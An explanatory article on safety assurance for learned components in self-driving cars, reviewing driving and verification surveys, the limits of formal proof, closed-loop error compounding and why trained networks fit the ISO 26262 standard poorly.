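# Self-driving car surveys and the safety assurance of learned driving components

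## Learned components in a self-driving car and the meaning of assurance

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. Engineers have built such cars since the 1980s. In 2004 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and none of the 15 entrants finished. Stanford University's car Stanley won the repeat race a year later with the help of machine learning. Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues (2019) treat that win as a turning point in *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving*. By August 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

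A learned component is a part of the driving software, usually a neural network, whose behavior comes from training rather than from rules written by programmers. Engineers choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets the numbers from examples. An engineer can read ordinary code and ask why each line is there. A trained network has nothing comparable to read, so anyone who wants to show that it is safe needs some other kind of evidence. Some researchers propose mathematical proof. How much a proof could contribute depends on what the network does in the car, and on what people mean by "safe" and by "show".

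### From the kerb to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead. In the classical design, which Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe module by module in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, a chain of separate programs handles the event. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) record raw data, and a localization program works out where the car is on its map. Perception uses the data to estimate what is around the car, here one pedestrian who is 20 metres away and walking left at 1.5 metres per second. Prediction forecasts her path over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a trajectory that keeps the car in its lane and stops it short of her. Control converts the trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle.

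Perception is the step most likely to be learned. Before deep learning, engineers designed by hand the image features, such as patterns of edges, that a program used to recognise a person. Networks now derive their own features from labelled pictures. Prediction is usually learned too. Planning often combines learned and hand-written parts, and control still mostly uses hand-written feedback formulas, although any step can be built either way. Grigorescu and colleagues give the example of a learned object detector that feeds a classical path-search algorithm. Concas, Nurminen and colleagues (2020), however, argue in *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* that programmers should write in traffic law by hand because a network cannot simply infer it from training. The boundaries between steps also vary from car to car. Badue, Guidolini and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Driving Cars*,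 divide the software into only two main parts, perception and decision making, and call the partition within decision making "somewhat blurred".

A modular design makes faults easier to trace. If the car fails to brake, an engineer can check whether perception reported the pedestrian, and if it did, the fault lies in a later module. The drawback is that each module is improved at its own task, which may not make the car drive better. A detection score might count a missed pedestrian behind a fence the same as a missed pedestrian on the kerb. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, make the general point that detection metrics are only weakly related to planning. A further problem is that hand-written rules cannot cover every rare situation.

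Engineers build end-to-end models to address both complaints. They train one network, or a set of networks together, to turn sensor data into a planned path or a driving command, so that an error in the driving adjusts every part of the model at once. Tesla switched to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, in which, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single network replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code. In the purest form of this design, the network takes in pixels and outputs a brake command, and it may contain no number that represents a pedestrian 20 metres away.

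Few current designs are that pure. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes "modular end-to-end" systems, which keep perception, prediction and planning as recognisable stages but train them under a shared objective. Guan and colleagues therefore define end-to-end driving by what the training optimises, regardless of how much internal structure the system has. Waymo's deployed system also combines end-to-end training with internal structure. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that Waymo trains its main model end to end, but the model still outputs explicit objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks the trajectories it proposes. Waymo calls that layer "AI-based", so part of the check on the learned planner may itself be learned.

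Waymo argues publicly that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo's claim should be discounted somewhat because it has rivals who use the end-to-end approach. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* also finds the contrast between the two companies exaggerated, since Waymo's own researchers have published a model that maps camera data directly to trajectories. Still, the design matters a good deal for proving properties of a system. If the perception component outputs an explicit distance to the pedestrian, an engineer can specify what the planner must do at each distance. Without such a quantity, the requirement has to be written in terms of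 pixels, and nobody knows how to define "an image with a pedestrian in it" exactly.

### The network as a function

A neural network takes a list of numbers and returns another list. A small one has the form

y = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the input, y the output, and the function max(0, ·) acts on each entry of the list separately. The entries of W₁ and W₂ are the weights and those of b₁ and b₂ the biases. Training starts from more or less arbitrary values and nudges them, over many rounds, so as to shrink the gap between the network's outputs and the right answers in the training data, measured for instance by the sum of the squared differences. Larger networks repeat the same pattern through many layers.

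The function max(0, x), called the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For example, a unit might take the car's speed in metres per second and the distance to a pedestrian in metres, with weights 0.6 and −0.4 and bias 1. At 10 m/s and 10 metres, the sum is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, so the unit outputs 3. At the same speed and 30 metres, the sum is 6 − 12 + 1 = −5, so it outputs 0. This unit roughly detects when the car is moving fast and close to a pedestrian, but hardly any units in a real network are this easy to interpret.

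Concas and colleagues call complex networks black boxes because it is very hard, perhaps impossible, to tell what each layer is doing. The term can mislead, since the manufacturer has every weight and can compute the output for any input. But the manufacturer lacks an explanation of the network in terms a person could check. Proof methods require only the arithmetic, so mathematicians may be able to prove things about a network that nobody understands.

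### The closed loop

In a moving car, each command changes the car's position, which changes what the cameras record, and the new images become the next input. This cycle, which engineers call the closed loop, changes which errors matter.

Take two networks that steer along a straight road at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and issue ten commands a second. An engineer first compares their commands with a human driver's on five seconds of recorded video. The first network turns the car 0.05 degrees too far left at every one of the fifty commands. The second agrees with the human every time but once, when it is off by 2.5 degrees. The average error is the same for both. On the road, if the second network steers back at its next command, its car ends up about 9 centimetres off its line. If the first network never steers back, its car is over two metres off after the same five seconds, having crossed the edge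 of an ordinary lane after about three. (A single large error can still kill someone if it comes beside a cyclist.)

When a network fails to steer back to the middle of the lane, the reason is often that it learned by imitation. Human drivers stay near the middle, so their recordings contain few images from a car that is drifting out of the lane, and the network gets little guidance for that situation. Guan and colleagues explain that once a learned driver leaves the states that the human drivers visited, its errors can compound until the car leaves the road or hits something. The problem is about as old as the technique, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces it to Dean Pomerleau's work of 1988.

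*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) adds theoretical support for this worry. It proves that when commands can take any value in a range, as a steering angle can, imitation errors can grow exponentially with time, even in a physical system that damps out small disturbances by itself. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings of an expert can avoid this growth. The paper also shows that imitation works when the expert's data are spread widely enough, which fits the practice of adding artificial swerves and recoveries to the training set. Developers also train networks by trial and error in simulation, where a network can learn from the consequences of its own mistakes.

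### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

How much a network's errors matter also depends on whether a person is watching. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the standards body SAE International, defines the usual scale. At Level 0 the human does all the sustained driving. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both, but the human supervises throughout. At Level 3 the system does the whole driving task, and the human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, but it works only under stated conditions. At Level 5 those conditions no longer apply.

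SAE International's levels of driving automation describe who the designer intended to be responsible for what, not how skillfully the car drives. Tesla's supervised product is Level 2 even on a trip where the driver never touches the wheel, and a driver who ignores the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver under SAE's definitions. A Level 4 label is therefore no evidence that a car drives well, but errors at that level are more serious because no human is there to catch them.

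The stated conditions, such as the roads, weather, speeds and times of day for which the designers built the system, are called its operational design domain (ODD). SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that drives only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The term has legal force in the European Union, whose rules define an automated driving feature as one for use within an ODD, and a draft United Nations regulation also emphasizes it, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

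The boundaries of an operational design domain (ODD) are imprecise. A highway system that requires visible lane lines may follow the car ahead over a short stretch where the lines have faded, and ask the human to take over only if they stay faint for longer. A manual can simply say "fair weather", but a proof needs somebody to choose a number, such as the minimum grip the tyres will have.

### What a proof covers and what assurance needs

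A specification is a precise statement of what a component must do for every input it may receive. For example, it might require the controller to command full braking whenever the car is moving at between 5 and 14 m/s and a pedestrian stands in its path less than 20 metres ahead. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that most verification work needs a specification, whatever the technique.

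Testing means running the system on chosen cases and looking at the results. An engineer who tries ten thousand combinations of speed and distance learns only about those ten thousand. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover all of the infinitely many combinations. *D4+* (2025) defines it as a guarantee for all possible inputs and all starting states. Engineers also use "verification" alone more loosely, to include testing. *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the traditional distinction that verification checks whether the builders are building the system right, while validation checks whether they are building the right system. The specification above would pass verification but fail validation, because it requires nothing of the car while the pedestrian is still on the kerb and about to step off.

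Assurance is the wider goal of confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The evidence can include proofs, tests, and an examination of how the developers worked. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) asks whether the training data were complete and balanced, and whether the developers kept the data for checking a model separate from its training data.

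A correct proof can still give poor assurance if the car drives in conditions that the proof doesn't model. Suppose an engineer proves that a car braking from 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) always stops within 15 metres. The proof assumes a dry road on which the brakes slow the car by 7 m/s every second, so the stopping distance is 14² / (2 × 7) = 14 metres. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s every second, the same car needs 24.5 metres to stop, and it hits a pedestrian 20 metres away at 6 m/s (about 22 km/h).

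The wrong model can hide a faulty controller. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a model whose assumptions restrict the vehicle so tightly that it can only brake. Any controller, including a broken one, can then be proved safe, because its choices don't affect the proof. *Computational Logic* (2017) concludes that people must check the model by other means, such as expert judgement and systematic testing, and calls it a misconception that proof makes testing unnecessary. A car depends on more conditions than a computer chip does, but even for a verified chip, *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) lists some of what must also hold before the device works as intended: correct fabrication and installation, correct data, and correct power.

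People often confuse three separate claims. The first is that a network is accurate on average, which describes its performance on a set of test data. Such a network can still fail badly on particular inputs. Concas and colleagues mention patterns of black rectangles on a road sign that look harmless to a person but disrupt the sign's detection. A low average error also doesn't show whether errors cancel or accumulate in the closed loop.

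Another claim is that the network satisfies a property for every input in a specified set. The claim does not cover inputs outside that set. The property may also be too weak to be useful. For example, a controller that always commands full braking satisfies the pedestrian specification, but is useless for driving because the car never moves.

The claim that the car is safe on the road concerns brakes, tyres, other people's driving and how often someone gets hurt. It does not follow from either of the other two claims or strictly require them. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image may find her a tenth of a second later, in time for the car to stop. Waymo writes of AI whose safety is "proven, not just promised", and cites a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. This evidence about the cars' performance on the road comes from counting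 crashes rather than from a theorem about their networks.

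## What surveys of self-driving cars say about safety

Newcomers to self-driving cars usually learn about the field from surveys, long articles that sort hundreds of papers by the problem they address. General surveys explain at length how to make a car drive, but the space they give to showing that it drives safely varies widely. Other surveys cover only testing. Researchers who prove properties of neural networks have written their own surveys, which mention cars mainly as a reason for the work.

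### Surveys of how the cars drive

Badue and colleagues survey cars built since the DARPA races that can drive themselves at Level 3 or above. They devote one chapter to perception, covering localization, mapping, moving objects and traffic signs, and another to decision making, from choosing a route to moving the steering wheel. They then describe their own research car and review the industry. There is no chapter on assurance. In a one-paragraph conclusion, they write that much remains to be done before the public can have Level 5 cars, but they don't say whether that includes showing that the cars are safe.

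Badue and colleagues discuss safety as something for the car to handle. Their car, IARA, is a converted Ford Escape that drove 74 km on Brazilian roads one night in 2017. It runs an obstacle avoider, a program that simulates the trajectory the planner has just proposed and slows the car down if the simulation ends in a crash. Another program monitors the other modules and restarts any that stop working properly. Badue and colleagues explain what these programs do and remark that there isn't much literature on obstacle avoiders, but they don't discuss how to establish that the obstacle avoider catches the crashes it should.

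Most of the decision making the surveys describe is ordinary code. They list three main control techniques. A PID controller sets the steering effort from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Model predictive control simulates the car a short way into the future and picks the commands with the best predicted result. Pure pursuit chooses a point ahead on the path and steers the car along a circular arc to it. An engineer can write any of the three in a few lines and inspect it.

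The exception is IARA's steering. The steering hardware responded to commands with a delay, and above about 25 km/h a PID controller could no longer compensate for it. The team trained a neural network to predict how the hardware would respond, and a model predictive controller used those predictions to send its commands early. The car could then drive itself at up to 37 km/h. The network is a learned component, and a bad prediction could put the car in the wrong place. But an ordinary optimization program still chose the commands, so the network is not a neural controller, meaning a network that outputs driving commands such as steering angles.

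One learned component in the survey makes a driving decision. Researchers used situations labelled by a human driver to train a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier than a neural network, to decide whether a car should stop at a roundabout or go. Badue and colleagues give its success rate in real-world experiments as 98.2%, or about one failure in every 56 attempts. They do not say whether the failures were needless stops or dangerous entries, which matters more for safety than the percentage.

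Grigorescu and colleagues also published their survey in 2019, but it gives a very different picture of the technology. They organise the field around deep learning and describe a learned version of every stage from perception to motion control. For the classical versions, they refer readers to a 2016 survey of planning and control by Paden and colleagues, which Badue and colleagues also use to explain how the software fits together. The two 2019 surveys therefore differ largely because each team chose to collect different papers, and neither is good evidence of how much of a typical self-driving car's software was learned at the time.

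In their chapter on control, Grigorescu and colleagues separate two ways of using learning. A learning controller keeps a hand-written model of the car and adds a trained correction:

z(t+1) = f(z(t), u(t)) + h(z(t))

Here z is the state of the car, such as its position, heading and speed, and u is the command. Engineers derive the formula f from physics, and the learned part, h, accounts for effects that f misses. The controller uses the sum of f and h to predict where each possible command would lead. Grigorescu and colleagues consider it a major advantage that engineers can still use established methods to design the controller and analyse its stability.

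End-to-end control has no such formula, because the network turns images directly into commands. The survey lists twelve end-to-end systems, starting with ALVINN, a three-layer network that followed roads in the 1990s. Few of the twelve resemble a car in traffic. Three took their images from racing games, one steered an off-road truck 50 cm long, and one steered a small replica car using a hobbyist's computer.

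Unlike Badue and colleagues, Grigorescu and colleagues give safety its own section. They note that machine learning researchers have no agreed definition of safety, and they borrow an example of a possible safety requirement for a learned component. In this example, a pedestrian detector must locate a person 100 metres away to within 20 cm sideways, with a false negative rate of 1% (people it misses) and a false positive rate of 5% (people it reports who are not there). The requirement assumes that the car can react in time from 100 metres, and other sensors may reduce the error rates further.

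This is a very different kind of requirement from one that a network must meet for every input. The 1% depends on which people and streets the car meets, so nobody could prove it by analysing the network alone. The requirement also doesn't specify how the misses are distributed across images. Successive images of one person are nearly identical, so whatever hides her in one, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, probably hides her in the next. A detector that processes ten images a second could therefore miss her for a whole second, which would almost never happen if the misses were independent.

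Most of the survey's remedies are engineering practices, such as safety monitors that stop the driving software when they detect a failure, tools that trace mistakes back to bad training data, and written requirements for how engineers gather the data. One learned planner in the survey has a trained part that optimizes for comfort and progress and an untrained part that enforces hard safety constraints. Grigorescu and colleagues conclude that learned techniques are becoming effective and reliable even where safety is critical, but they call complete safety assurance "still an open question". In their final notes, they list proving functional safety (roughly, that the electronics will not malfunction dangerously) as a major challenge.

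End-to-end driving was one branch of the subject in 2019, but by 2026 whole surveys covered it. The 2026 survey by Guan and colleagues describes how errors compound. This description is useful to anyone designing a test or a training set, but it does not establish a limit on how far a learned driver can go wrong.

### Surveys of testing and proof

Concas and colleagues start with concerns that the general surveys raise late or omit. Accidents have made people doubt self-driving cars, and testing them on public roads would take far too long and put other drivers at risk. They propose testing in simulation instead, and review simulated towns that reproduce streets, physics and traffic laws, as well as software that turns a picture of a summer road into a convincing snowy one. To simulate other drivers, they favour a model from game theory in which a level-0 driver ignores everyone else, a level-1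 driver assumes the others are at level 0, and so on. This pattern matches how people reason in some experiments.

Concas and colleagues also cover fault injection, in which engineers distort a sensor's data or corrupt the driving software to see how the car copes. One version uses machine learning to search for the combinations of situation and fault most likely to cause a disaster. They do not review mathematical proof as a method. They say a validation framework aims to test the car in every possible scenario, but they also call the possible traffic scenarios virtually infinite. No amount of simulation can meet that aim, and they regard validation as an open research problem.

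*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019), a review carried out with Volvo and other Swedish companies, covers 64 papers on checking safety-critical systems that use machine learning. The reviewers started with 14 papers and found the rest by following citations in both directions. Among the solutions the papers proposed, eight were formal methods, seven control theory, seven probabilistic methods, five test design and four guidelines for the development process. The lead for formal methods is too small to mean much, but the counts do show that proof was a mainstream suggestion.

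Borg and colleagues found one cluster of 29 papers from 2002 to 2007, mostly about neural networks in adaptive flight controllers, and another of 25 papers from 2013 to 2016, mostly about cars. Researchers were studying how to verify neural controllers in aircraft well before cars became the standard example. The review also found that none of the proposed solutions addressed how to specify what a learned component should do, which is a particular problem for proof because a proof needs a specification.

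Borg and colleagues also asked 49 practitioners to rate the list of solutions in the summer of 2017. Of these, 20 worked mainly on cars and 14 in aerospace. The practitioners favoured simulated testing, which 18 rated extremely promising and another 12 moderately promising. Only ten thought their own organisation was well prepared to check systems that use machine learning. The sample is weak because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and no respondent claimed to be an expert in machine learning. The ratings may therefore partly reflect which methods people already knew. The researchers also recommend simulated tests of the whole system, together with "safety cages", which are supervising programs that hand over to simpler software when the input looks unlike the training data.

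Researchers who favour proof have their own surveys. In *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, Tran and Xiang (2020) open with the success of neural networks in driving and aircraft collision avoidance. They point out that a slight change in the input can make a network respond wrongly, and call for methods beyond testing that provide formal guarantees. They divide the research into work on the network alone and work on the network together with the physical system it controls. The rest of the survey is mainly a catalogue of techniques.

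They return to road driving when they discuss testing, describing a tool that adds rain, fog and lighting changes to driving images to provoke mistakes. Among the proof methods, the network they single out as a benchmark for later papers belongs to a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. That choice makes sense technically, because such a network takes only a few numbers describing two aircraft, and an expert can write down what it should advise. A network that reads camera images takes far more numbers, and an expert can't write down what it should output for them.

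### How verification papers cite driving

Papers on individual proof methods make stronger claims about cars, and their references don't always support those claims. In *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang and Johnson (2018) write that neural networks "have been deployed in high-assurance systems such as self-driving vehicles". The only reference they give for self-driving vehicles is a 2016 NVIDIA paper about a network that steers a car using images from a single front camera.

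Grigorescu and colleagues describe that network, PilotNet, in some detail. It has about 250,000 adjustable numbers, and it learned from recordings of human drivers in varied weather and light and on different kinds of road. NVIDIA scored it by the share of the time that it drove without help:

autonomy = (1 − 6n/T) × 100

where n is the number of times a human had to intervene, T is the length of the drive in seconds, and 6 seconds is the time allowed for the human to take over and bring the car back. The network scored 98% on a 20 km drive in New Jersey. If NVIDIA worked out the score for that drive with the same formula, a human intervened about once every five minutes. At an average of 50 km/h, that makes roughly five interventions in a drive of 24 minutes.

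This was an impressive experiment for 2016, but it used a test car with a person ready to take over, and the network controlled only the steering. It does not support the claim that anyone had put neural controllers into high-assurance vehicles. Xiang and Johnson go on to say that such controllers are confined to systems with the lowest levels of safety integrity, because nobody can predict all their outputs. That seems the more accurate description of the time, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim about deployment.

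In *Verisig* (2018), Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues present a tool for proving that a system with a neural controller stays safe. As motivation, they write that recent Tesla and Uber crashes underscore the need to understand neural networks better and to verify the systems that use them. They cite two US government documents for the crashes, and cite the one on the Uber crash again as their evidence that autonomous vehicles use neural networks.

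In the 2016 Tesla crash, a car running on Autopilot drove into a truck that was crossing the road. Grigorescu and colleagues attribute the crash to misclassification of a tall white truck against a bright sky. Autopilot at that time required human supervision. Ivanov and colleagues cite an investigation by the federal safety regulator, which closed it without finding a defect. In the Uber crash of March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the investigators' preliminary report, the car's sensors had registered her about six seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. Uber had disabled emergency braking for when the computer was driving and relied on the operator to brake, but the system was not designed to alert the operator.

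Both crashes show that driving software can fail to recognise what is in front of it, and that a human supervisor may not compensate. Neither crash involved a neural controller that gave a bad command despite receiving correct information. Ivanov and colleagues can rule out that kind of failure because their method checks a network that receives measurements of the system's state. If the measurements leave out the truck, the proof does not apply. The crashes are therefore a good reason to study perception, but they only indirectly support verifying controllers.

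The demonstrations in these papers are even less like road driving. One of Ivanov and colleagues' two examples is a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. The other is a small flying robot that must stay within 32 cm of a moving reference point. Xiang and Johnson verify a network with five hidden units and randomly chosen weights, connected to a randomly chosen linear system, over a short run of time steps. That network has 21 adjustable numbers, compared with PilotNet's 250,000.

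A paper about a new method can reasonably use a small example, because the example only has to show that the method works at all. Researchers can also reasonably start on a problem before it becomes urgent, and neural networks have taken over much more of the driving since 2018. But readers who don't separate a paper's introduction from its result may wrongly conclude that researchers have verified the sort of network that drives a car.

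### The argument in five premises

Behind these introductions lies an argument that the papers usually give only in fragments. In full, it runs as follows.

1. Neural networks carry out driving tasks on which people's safety depends.
2. Engineers cannot specify and review a network in the way they specify and review ordinary software.
3. Testing cannot provide enough evidence before the cars go on the road.
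4. Mathematical proof can cover conditions that nobody has tested.
5. What researchers prove about a model of the car carries over to the real car.

The conclusion is that developers should formally verify neural controllers.

Tran and Xiang state versions of the first three premises in their opening paragraphs. Ivanov and colleagues state the third more technically. They explain that the traditional way to assess a learning algorithm is to put a limit on its expected generalization error, the difference between its error on the training examples and its error on new ones. Such limits normally assume that the new examples come from the same source as the old, which may not be true in the closed loop of a moving car. It is also hard to get a limit tight enough to be useful for a network with thousands of inputs and millions of adjustable numbers.

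Premises 2 and 3 rule out the alternatives to proof. If either is false, a manufacturer could get its assurance from code review or from enough test driving instead. Verification researchers are best placed to establish premise 4, and most of their papers are about it. Premise 5 gets the least attention, perhaps because it concerns brakes, weather and pedestrians, and no theorem about a network can settle it.

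Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The argument also needs the premise that verifying the network is worth the time and money, because another approach might achieve as much with less. For example, developers might write a simple program that overrides the network's dangerous commands, and verify that program instead of the network.

The argument also shifts from neural networks in general in premise 1 to neural controllers in the conclusion. A car could satisfy the premise by using a network to detect pedestrians, while a hand-written formula computes every command to the wheels. The argument would then give a reason to worry about the detector, but not to verify a neural controller, because the car wouldn't have one.

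### Whether networks do safety-relevant driving tasks

The first premise holds for perception. In 2019, Grigorescu and colleagues already called deep learning the main technology behind many perception systems, and the designs of 2026 depend on it more heavily. Borg and colleagues illustrated the safety risk at their workshops with Swedish industry, using the example of a camera system that looks for animals on the road. The car may hit a moose that the network misses, or brake hard for one that isn't there and get hit from behind. Because both mistakes can hurt people, engineers cannot make the detector safe simply by making it more cautious.

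Planning has changed the most since the surveys of 2019. Badue and colleagues described planners that search through candidate trajectories using hand-written cost functions, and Grigorescu and colleagues covered learned planners mostly as research. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla has since replaced thousands of lines of rules with a neural network. Waymo's 2025 account of its own system describes a main model trained end to end. Both companies now use learning to help decide where the car goes, as well as to detect what is around it. These systems support the premise much better than the 2016 experiment that Xiang and Johnson cited.

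With Tesla's supervised product, a mistake by the network is dangerous mainly when the driver misses it too, as happened in the Uber crash. Waymo's robotaxis have nobody at the wheel, so how often the onboard checking layer intervenes, and how well, determines how much safety depends on the main model alone. Waymo describes that layer as AI-based too, so the driving still relies on learned components.

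These descriptions come largely from the companies or from people who rely on what the companies publish. In 2026, carmakers have commercial reasons to present their software as advanced AI, and companies that sell driverless rides also have reasons to stress their safeguards. Still, the claim that neural networks do important driving work would be false only if the companies had badly misdescribed their own products, and the technical surveys of 2026 also support it.

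The evidence is thinner for control in the narrow sense, which means turning a planned path into steering angle and brake pressure. This step is still mostly done with hand-written feedback formulas. Waymo's main model proposes trajectories, so it is a learned planner rather than a neural controller in the strict sense. A design like Tesla's counts as a neural controller if the network outputs commands, but not if it outputs a path that a conventional controller then follows. A bad path and a bad command can both cause a crash, but the distinction matters for proof because a planner outputs a whole path over several seconds, and the specification has to cover how that path fits the movements of everyone nearby.

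The first premise is true today, more so than when verification researchers began to cite it. But the networks that make it true are large, take in camera images or other raw sensor data, and mostly produce detections and trajectories. The networks that Xiang and Johnson, and Ivanov and colleagues, verified in 2018 were small and took in a few exact numbers. An argument that starts from the deployed networks and ends with proofs about the small ones has to account for these differences, and it can only do so in the fifth premise.

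## Why trained networks do not fit automotive safety standards

The second premise is that engineers cannot specify and review a trained network the way they do ordinary software. For cars, the ordinary process is set out in ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011, with a second edition in 2018. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines where machine learning breaks the first edition's assumptions. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) then goes through the standard's software requirements one by one.

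### From a hazard to a line of code

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, listing the ways a malfunction could hurt somebody, such as the brakes coming on by themselves on a motorway or failing to come on when a child runs out. They rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver or someone else could still prevent the harm. The ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). Hazards below A need only normal quality management. Hazards in a car with nobody at the wheel tend to get higher levels, because no driver can step in.

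Each hazard leads to a safety goal, which takes on the hazard's level. Engineers break the goal down into functional requirements, then technical ones, and finally requirements on individual pieces of hardware and software, which all inherit its level. Suppose the goal is that the car stops for any pedestrian it has room to stop for. One software requirement might be to command full braking whenever v²/14 + 2 is greater than the distance to the pedestrian in metres, where v is the car's speed in metres per second, v²/14 is the stopping distance on a dry road, and 2 is a safety margin. A programmer can write that in one line of code, and a reviewer can compare the line with the requirement, the requirement with the one above it, and so on up to the original hazard.

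Engineers draw this process as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements to the code, and the right arm runs up through tests of single units, combined units and the complete software. The integrity level determines how much work each step takes. The standard specifies how strongly each technique is recommended at each level. For example, using two independent pieces of software for the same job carries no recommendation at levels A and B, but is recommended at C and highly recommended at D.

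This process does not require anyone to measure how often the finished program fails. According to Salay and Czarnecki, the standard rests on the principle that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the risk from software failures to an acceptable level. Developers of a trained network have a measured error rate but no chain of requirements leading down to the weights.

### Training data in place of a specification

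The chain holds only if each level fully describes what the level below must do. The braking rule meets that condition, but Salay and colleagues explain that the program that finds the pedestrian does not. The requirement to "identify pedestrians" traces up to the hazard, but the level below it is a collection of labelled pictures.

Unlike a specification, which covers every possible input, a training set covers only the pictures in it. Dangerous situations are rare, so the set may contain few of them. Training also doesn't count as a check on the network. It adjusts the network until the outputs match the training data, so a match shows little more than that the training worked.

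Engineers train a network to find pedestrians because nobody can write a full specification of what a pedestrian is, and the network doesn't fit the standard for the same reason. Better documentation would not solve this, because "pedestrian" is a human category. Salay and colleagues cite psychological evidence that rules capture such categories only partly and that people also need examples.

Trained components are also harder to review. Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the 34 techniques the 2011 edition lists for single software units do not apply to a trained component at all. One is the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose. Some of the others carry over easily. For instance, engineers can inject faults into a network by changing its weights at random.

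Salay and Czarnecki later separated the effect of lacking a specification from the effect of being unable to read the network. For each integrity level a, they calculated the share of methods that remain usable:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The sums run over all the methods m. C is 1 if the method still works and 0 if it doesn't, and R is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. The final percentages are averages over the four levels. For a component that people can read but that has no specification, 50% of the verification methods, such as inspecting or analysing the code, and 52% of the testing methods still work. For a component that has a specification but that nobody can read, the figures are 26% for verification and 97% for testing. A camera network usually has no specification and can't be read, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the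 testing methods work for it. These figures do not measure how many faults each method would find, but they support the premise as far as review is concerned.

Some of the standard's methods can still be applied to a network but no longer serve their purpose. At workshops that Borg and colleagues held with Swedish industry, participants asked what the standard's requirement for complete test coverage means for a network. In ordinary code, testers count which statements and branches their tests have run. The code that runs a network is mostly multiplication and addition, repeated in the same order for every input, so a test with a single picture can run nearly all of it. Researchers have proposed counting which units in the network become active instead, but a picture of a person the network fails to recognise may activate only units that earlier pictures had already activated.

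The participants also asked whether they could treat a misclassification as a hardware failure. ISO 26262 allows for random hardware failures and, for level D, sets a target below one dangerous failure per hundred million hours. It makes no such allowance for software errors on inputs that engineers have already tried, because they can fix those errors. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that every failure on the test set needs careful assessment, which is a heavy burden because almost every network fails on some test inputs. The comparison with hardware is also flawed because a worn-out chip affects one car, whereas every car in a fleet with the same weights makes the same mistake on the same picture.

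An end-to-end model fits the standard even less well. If one network maps pixels to steering, there are no separate units to specify, and any internal structure that engineers discover may change when they retrain it. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended in 2017 that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only inside individual components. Tesla and Waymo have since moved towards training the whole system together. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues also point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2024) that fine-tuning a general-purpose network for driving changes its weights, so evidence from earlier checks no longer applies.

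### A detector that misses one person in a hundred

One response is to replace the missing specification with numerical targets. The pedestrian detector in Grigorescu and colleagues' survey has four: a range of 100 metres, a sideways accuracy of 20 centimetres, 1% of people missed and 5% false alarms. Engineers can test against these targets, but they leave much of the detector's required behaviour unspecified.

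The range is adequate only at some speeds and on some roads. At 100 km/h on a dry road, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 55 metres to stop, which leaves 1.6 seconds to notice the person. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it needs more than 96 metres, which leaves about an eighth of a second. A detector that processes ten images a second has time for roughly one.

Twenty centimetres at that distance spans about a tenth of a degree, or three or four pixels on a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree view. The people who draw boxes around pedestrians in the training images have to be at least that accurate, or the network will learn their mistakes.

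The meaning of the 5% depends on what it is a percentage of. If the detector reports a nonexistent person in 5% of images, then at ten images a second it does so every two seconds on an empty road. Passengers wouldn't tolerate a car that braked each time. The car could brake only when three images in a row show a person, which would reduce false braking to about once in 14 minutes if the false alarms were independent. But at 100 km/h the car travels almost 6 metres while waiting for the two extra images, and the car on the wet road has less than 4 metres to spare. Waiting also wouldn't filter out a life-size poster of a person, which the detector would report in every image.

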